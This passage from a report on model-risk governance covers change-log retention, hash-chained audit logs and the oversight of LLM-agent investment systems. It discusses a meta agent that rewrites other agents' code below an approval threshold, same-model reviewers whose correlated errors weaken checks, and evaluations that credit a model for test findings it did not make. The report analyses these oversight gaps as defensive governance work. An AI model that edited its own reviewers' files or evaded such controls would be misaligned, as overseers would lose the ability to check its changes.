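The retention period for a change record should start on the day the version it covers goes out of use. A firm that deletes each record when its own minimum period expires can end up with an order it can't explain. Suppose a high-frequency trader releases an algorithm on 11 January 2021 and replaces it on 16 December 2024. It has to keep the last day's orders until December 2029. If it also keeps each change record for five years from the date of the change, it will delete the approval in January 2026 and hold orders from the algorithm for almost four years without a record of who approved its use.

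Six months is also a short time to keep credit-scoring logs. A borrower may learn only in the seventh month that a lender's refusal was a mistake, and by then the log that could explain it may be gone. But the logs may also contain personal data that the lender has no right to keep forever, so the lender could keep the version record for as long as anyone might dispute a decision and delete the personal details sooner.

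### Making an edit visible

Keeping a log for years is of little use if somebody can rewrite it undetected. A common protection is to chain the entries by hashing each new one together with the previous entry's hash, so that every hash depends on every entry up to that point.

A version small enough to check by hand shows how this works. The invented bank logs each change to k, the number of past years it averages. It turns each entry into a number by writing the day of the month and then the new k, so "4 March, k = 3" becomes 43. To get an entry's code, it multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the entry's number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. For the first entry, it uses zero as the previous code.

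| Entry | Original calculation | Original code | After changing entry 2 to k = 2 | New code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 2 March, k = 2 | 0 + 22 = 22 | 22 | 0 + 22 = 22 | 22 |
| 2: 4 March, k = 3 | 154 + 43 = 197 | 3 | 154 + 42 = 196 | 2 |
| 3: 9 March, k = 2 | 21 + 92 = 113 | 16 | 14 + 92 = 106 | 9 |

Suppose the bank published a forecast on 5 March, and the analyst later wants to hide that k was 3 that day. If the analyst edits only the text of entry 2, an auditor who recalculates its code gets 2, but the stored code is 3. If the analyst also changes that code to 2, the auditor gets 9 for entry 3, but the stored code is 16. To hide the edit, the analyst has to replace every later code as well.

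An analyst with full control of the log can do this. The codes 22, 2 and 9 are consistent with each other, so the log alone would not reveal the edit. To detect it, the auditor needs a copy of the last original code, 16, in a place the analyst can't reach. With that copy, the auditor could also tell if someone had deleted entry 3 and pretended that the log ended with entry 2. The bank should therefore run the log on a system that modellers can't write to directly, under an administrator who doesn't report to them, and automatically send the latest code to internal audit. A dishonest administrator would have at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed if the bank sends the code hourly, but may have weeks if it sends the code monthly.

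A real log uses a hash such as SHA-256 instead of the simple sum, because with only 97 possible codes the analyst could soon find a different entry with the same code. Chaining also works when the bank deletes entries at the end of a retention period. If it deletes entry 1 but keeps its code, 22, an auditor can still check entries 2 and 3.

Since hashes can't restore an altered entry, a broker that relies on the audit-trail option in rule 17a-4 also needs protected copies of the entries.

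The chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the analyst had set k to 3 on 4 March and typed "k = 2" into the log, the codes would have been 22, 2 and 9, and every later check of the chain would have passed. The chain also can't reveal a change that nobody logged, or that the analyst was using a colleague's password. The bank can make false entries harder by having the release program read k from the live model, take the user's identity from the login, and write the entry itself. A nightly check like the one that would have helped Two Sigma would also have exposed the false entry on 4 March, by finding k = 3 in the live model and k = 2 in the log.

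## A portfolio run by AI agents: versions the firm does not control

A nightly check can compare a live setting with the log only if the firm can read that setting. When a forecast depends on a language model that runs on another company's servers, the firm usually can't read the model's parameters, and the provider can replace them. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes an investment process that relies on such models at almost every stage.

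Ang and colleagues give 44 agents the work of strategic asset allocation, in which a large investor decides how to divide its money among broad classes such as American shares, government bonds and gold. Each agent is a program in which a language model follows written instructions, runs scripts and writes a report. People write the investment policy statement, which sets the fund's goals and limits, and a committee can approve or reject the result.

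### Which agents forecast, challenge and decide

| Job | Agent | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Macro agent | The state of the economy, with a written report |
| Forecast | One agent per asset class | Expected return, volatility, confidence and a memo |
| Forecast | Covariance agent | How the asset classes move together |
| Propose | 21 portfolio agents | A set of weights and the reasons for them |
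| Challenge | The same 21 agents | 42 reviews of each other's proposals, then votes |
| Challenge | Chief risk officer agent | A risk report on each proposal |
| Decide | Chief investment officer agent | Final weights and a memo to the board |
| Revise | Meta agent | Changes to the other agents' code and instructions |

Scripts do the arithmetic, and the language models make the judgements, which can change a forecast substantially. For fast-growing American companies, the methods that Ang and colleagues list gave expected returns between 3.2% and 13.3% a year, and a weighted average of the methods came to 8.2%. The language model chose 6.2%, giving 60% of the weight to methods based on current share prices, which were high. It could have chosen any figure within the range of the methods, which was the only hard limit on its answer.

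The challengers influenced the final portfolio less than the elaborate voting suggests. A method called maximum diversification came first in the vote, and weighting assets by market value came 19th. The chief investment officer agent then gave market-value weighting 11.1% of the portfolio, the largest share, and maximum diversification 3.1%. The five winners of the vote together received 22.1%, slightly less than the 23.8% they would have received if all 21 methods had counted equally.

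Ang and colleagues consider this an advantage. They use the review to remove faulty proposals and to make the top five agents revise theirs, while the final decision favours portfolios close to the average of all 21. That is a reasonable way to combine uncertain methods, but it isn't effective challenge in the supervisors' sense, because a reviewer can't force a change. The fund's hard limits are a stronger control. For example, one limit caps how far the final portfolio's returns are likely to stray from a benchmark of 60% shares and 40% bonds.

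The published test is a single run for March 2026. The resulting portfolio had an expected return of 6.9% and a volatility of 7.5%. If a fund had held the same weights from 1996 to 2026, its worst fall would have been 25.6%, against 34.3% for the benchmark. Ang and colleagues don't present this as evidence of skill, since the portfolio held only 44.9% in shares and should have fallen less anyway. They point out that nobody can cleanly backtest such a system, because language models are trained on text about the years in question. They report no repeats of the March run, so how much the portfolio would vary between runs is unknown.

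### What the version record must hold

For a boosted-tree model, the file of trained parameters completes the version record. A firm that rents a language model does not have this file, and the model's answers depend on much more than its parameters. *Recursive Governance* (2026) treats the effective model as including the documents an agent retrieves, the tools it calls, the logic that coordinates the agents and the random sampling of words.

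| Part of the record | With a rented language model | Can the firm store it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data snapshot | Market data, plus every document and web page the agents read | Yes |
| Code commit | Scripts, agent descriptions and prompts | Yes |
| Transformation settings | Rules for formatting inputs and hiding names and dates | Yes |
| Hyperparameters | Temperature and other sampling settings | Yes |
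| Random seed | Seeds for sampling and for pairing reviewers | Yes, but it may not fix the output |
| Software environment | The firm's libraries and the provider's hardware | Only its own part |
| Trained parameters | The provider's model identifier | Only the name |
| Outputs | Every answer and report | Yes |

Outputs are an addition to the seven parts the invented bank stored. The bank did not need to store its outputs because it could always recompute its 3.50% forecast.

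Ang and colleagues document most of this, including the model version behind each agent, the sampling settings, the prompts and the agents' written reasoning. They don't mention keeping copies of web pages, although their agents search the web. If an agent reads an oil price on a news site and the site updates the page an hour later, the address in the log stays the same but a rerun uses a different price. The firm therefore needs a copy of the page, just as it needs data vintages.

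The weakest entry is the model identifier. Like the label "version 12", it could stay the same when the model changes, and the firm has nothing to hash. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested language models as reviewers over 900 sessions and recorded which model each outside review requested, but not which version the provider served. Song also had to discard one run of 30 sessions because 92% of the reviewers' findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that a model had produced them. A firm can avoid this second problem by saving the provider's raw response directly, before any other program or agent rewrites it.

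### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Providers update their language models and eventually retire them. Ang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can then exactly reproduce a recommendation that depended on the old model, and that an auditor may be unable to repeat the reasoning behind it. A firm that rents a model can follow every procedure and still lose access to its parameters, whereas a bank that loses the parameters of its own model has made a mistake.

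A rerun can fail to reproduce the original output even while the model is still available. A language model writes text in small pieces, and for each piece it gives every candidate a score. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice, and at a temperature of zero the program always takes the candidate with the highest score. But providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the rounding errors in the scores. If two candidates have nearly equal scores, these errors can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different piece. The output can therefore depend on how busy the provider was, which the customer can't record.

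A small change in judgement can noticeably change the forecast, even when the data, code and prompt stay the same. Suppose a rerun gave the price-based methods 50% of the weight for fast-growing American companies instead of 60%, and moved the difference to the method that adjusts for the state of the economy. The price-based methods forecast about 3.4% and the other method about 10.0%, so the combined forecast would rise by 0.1 × (10.0 − 3.4), or about 0.7 points, from 6.2% to 6.9%.

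### Pinned versions, fixed tests and archives

Ang and colleagues pin the model version during each review cycle, so every agent requests the same named version until the cycle ends. This prevents a routine upgrade from altering half of the forecasts midway, but it works only while the provider keeps that version available and unchanged. Before the provider retires a version, the firm should run it alongside its replacement, as the Atlanta Fed did with GDPNow, because it can't compare them afterwards. A firm that needs more certainty can use a model whose parameters it can download, store and hash, though it then has to run the hardware and may have to accept a weaker model.

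Ang and colleagues also suggest testing the agents periodically on a fixed set of cases. If a new version answers the same cases very differently, the firm knows something has changed. To find the cause, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) suggests replaying tasks with one part of the system, such as document retrieval, held fixed or switched off. The cause matters because a firm may need to replace a weak model, but can often stop an agent misusing a tool by restricting its permissions.

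A fixed test set has to be larger than people might expect. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, gives the formula for a system that passes all of n independent cases:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A system that passes all 12 cases could still fail about 22% of the time, at 95% confidence. To lower that bound to 1%, a firm needs 299 cases, all passed. Slight variations on one case don't count as independent cases. Past cases also favour newer models, because their training data may include what happened next. Removing names and dates helps, but Ang and colleagues don't claim that it solves the problem.

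The most useful record for an auditor is an archive of exact prompts, outputs and model identifiers. If it holds the 6.2% that the language model chose, the auditor can feed that figure into the stored scripts and recompute every later step that involves only code. The auditor can't find out what the old model would have chosen if one input had been different, which is often the useful question when a forecast has gone wrong. The agents' written reasons don't fully answer it either, because they are further output from the same language model. They show what the committee read but don't prove what produced the number.

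### An agent that can edit the others

After each rebalancing period, the meta agent compares past forecasts with what happened, looks for weaknesses, tests improvements and rewrites the other agents' code and prompts. A person must approve changes above a materiality threshold. Below the threshold, the same agent makes, tests and releases the change, which violates separation of duties.

As safeguards, the system logs each change with its evidence and lets the meta agent edit only a declared list of files, which excludes the investment policy statement and the instructions for complying with it. But Ang and colleagues don't say that the reviewers' other instructions are off limits, or say whether the threshold applies to the total of many small changes. A firm using this design should protect all the challengers' files and apply the threshold to the cumulative change.

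The edits also rest on little evidence. The meta agent looks back over three years, and the published share forecasts have a three-year horizon, so each asset class supplies only one complete, non-overlapping result. The meta agent should log rejected improvements as well, because a validator needs to count them as trials.

### Is a second agent a second pair of eyes?

Ang and colleagues worry that if all the agents share one language model, their errors may be correlated, and 21 apparently different methods may amount to "a single hidden bet". Recent research suggests that errors are correlated even between models from different companies.

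*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for the effective number of trials, three such models are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2 independent forecasters, and 21 are equivalent to only 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1. These models are no longer new, but better ones may not be more independent, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a basic design.

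Changing the kind of checker may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that mixing model families lowered the correlation but did not remove the shared blind spot.

There is still a decent case for letting one agent check another, because a reviewer doesn't have to be fully independent to catch mistakes. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, or about 21 more errors. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper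 model from another company did no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

The 21 portfolio methods in the investment system are also ordinary code, and several don't use the return forecasts, so a language model's mistake about American shares can't affect all of them in the same way. Ang and colleagues think the risk lies mainly in the judging steps, and suggest using a different model family for each group of methods.

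Separation of duties protects against both unauthorised changes and honest mistakes. Two agents running on the same model can prevent unauthorised changes when only the reviewing agent has the password that releases a new version, because the developing agent can't then release its own work. They are bad at catching honest mistakes, since whatever misled the developing agent may well mislead the reviewing agent. If the developers write the reviewing agent's instructions, they are also in effect choosing their own validator. A firm should treat a same-model review as an extra test, have someone outside the development team write the reviewing agent's instructions, and leave approval to a person.

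That person has to do more than sign. Ang and colleagues warn that a committee can lose track of an automated process and approve its memos without reading them closely. They suggest requiring the committee to record a response to every departure from the fund's targets. The March run would have required at least one response, because its volatility was below the intended range of 8% to 12%.

### AI validators in banks

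*Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (2025) describes one crew of agents that builds models and another that validates them. In the second crew, one agent compares the documentation with the firm's guide, another retrains the model with the same hyperparameters, and a third assesses whether the method suits its purpose. The researchers then checked every output by hand, so the study doesn't show that a bank could do without human validators.

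AI agents could save time for a bank with three validators and hundreds of models. Much of that saving may come from automating ordinary tests, which doesn't need a language model. Ahmadi Achachlouei shows how easily an evaluation can credit a language model with what those tests found. The test material is six versions of an invented credit scorecard with five planted faults. Ordinary automated tests detect three of the faults, so a script that only repeats the test report also scores three out of five. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added an automated test for a fourth fault, the script's score rose to four, although the script had not changed.

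Ahmadi Achachlouei would credit an agent only for faults that the automated tests miss. In one such case, the developer's note calls the scorecard's predictions acceptable, although the scorecard predicted 20 defaults in one group of borrowers and 45 occurred. The agent would also lose marks for false alarms and for accepting the developer's false claims, and it could never approve a model. The evaluation has so far scored only scripts, so it is unknown whether a real agent would add anything.

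An agent must also save enough staff time to cover its cost. Suppose it costs $100,000 to set up and $100 per validation, and staff time costs $150 an hour. A bank that does 20 validations has to save more than (100,000 ÷ 20 + 100) ÷ 150 = 34 hours on each, after subtracting the time people spend checking the agent's work.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, so for several months American bank examiners had no document specific to such systems. The OCC issued one on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54. Following an executive order, it uses the term "super intelligence" for ordinary AI systems as well as advanced ones. The framework gives examiners points to consider. It creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

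Controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Uses with serious consequences may warrant less autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

The OCC suggests that some existing model-risk principles may be useful for validating and monitoring these systems. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to the system's consequences, speed of change, randomness and reliance on models that an outside provider keeps updating. Randomness and outside updates may make a past recommendation impossible to reproduce. Flexibility on independence makes sense for a drafting tool but would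 be risky for an agent whose forecasts set a bank's reserves.

Under "assurance", meaning evidence that controls are still working, the OCC has separate components on documentation and auditability and on internal audit and independent challenge. It also suggests that a bank's data governance may cover new data a system creates, including prompts, outputs and logs. A bank that archives these with the provider's model identifier could show them to an examiner as evidence. An examiner could also reasonably ask whether the agent that reviewed a forecast runs on the same model as the agent that made it.

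The framework applies only to banks that the OCC supervises. A pension fund that adopted Ang and colleagues' system would have to ask these questions itself.
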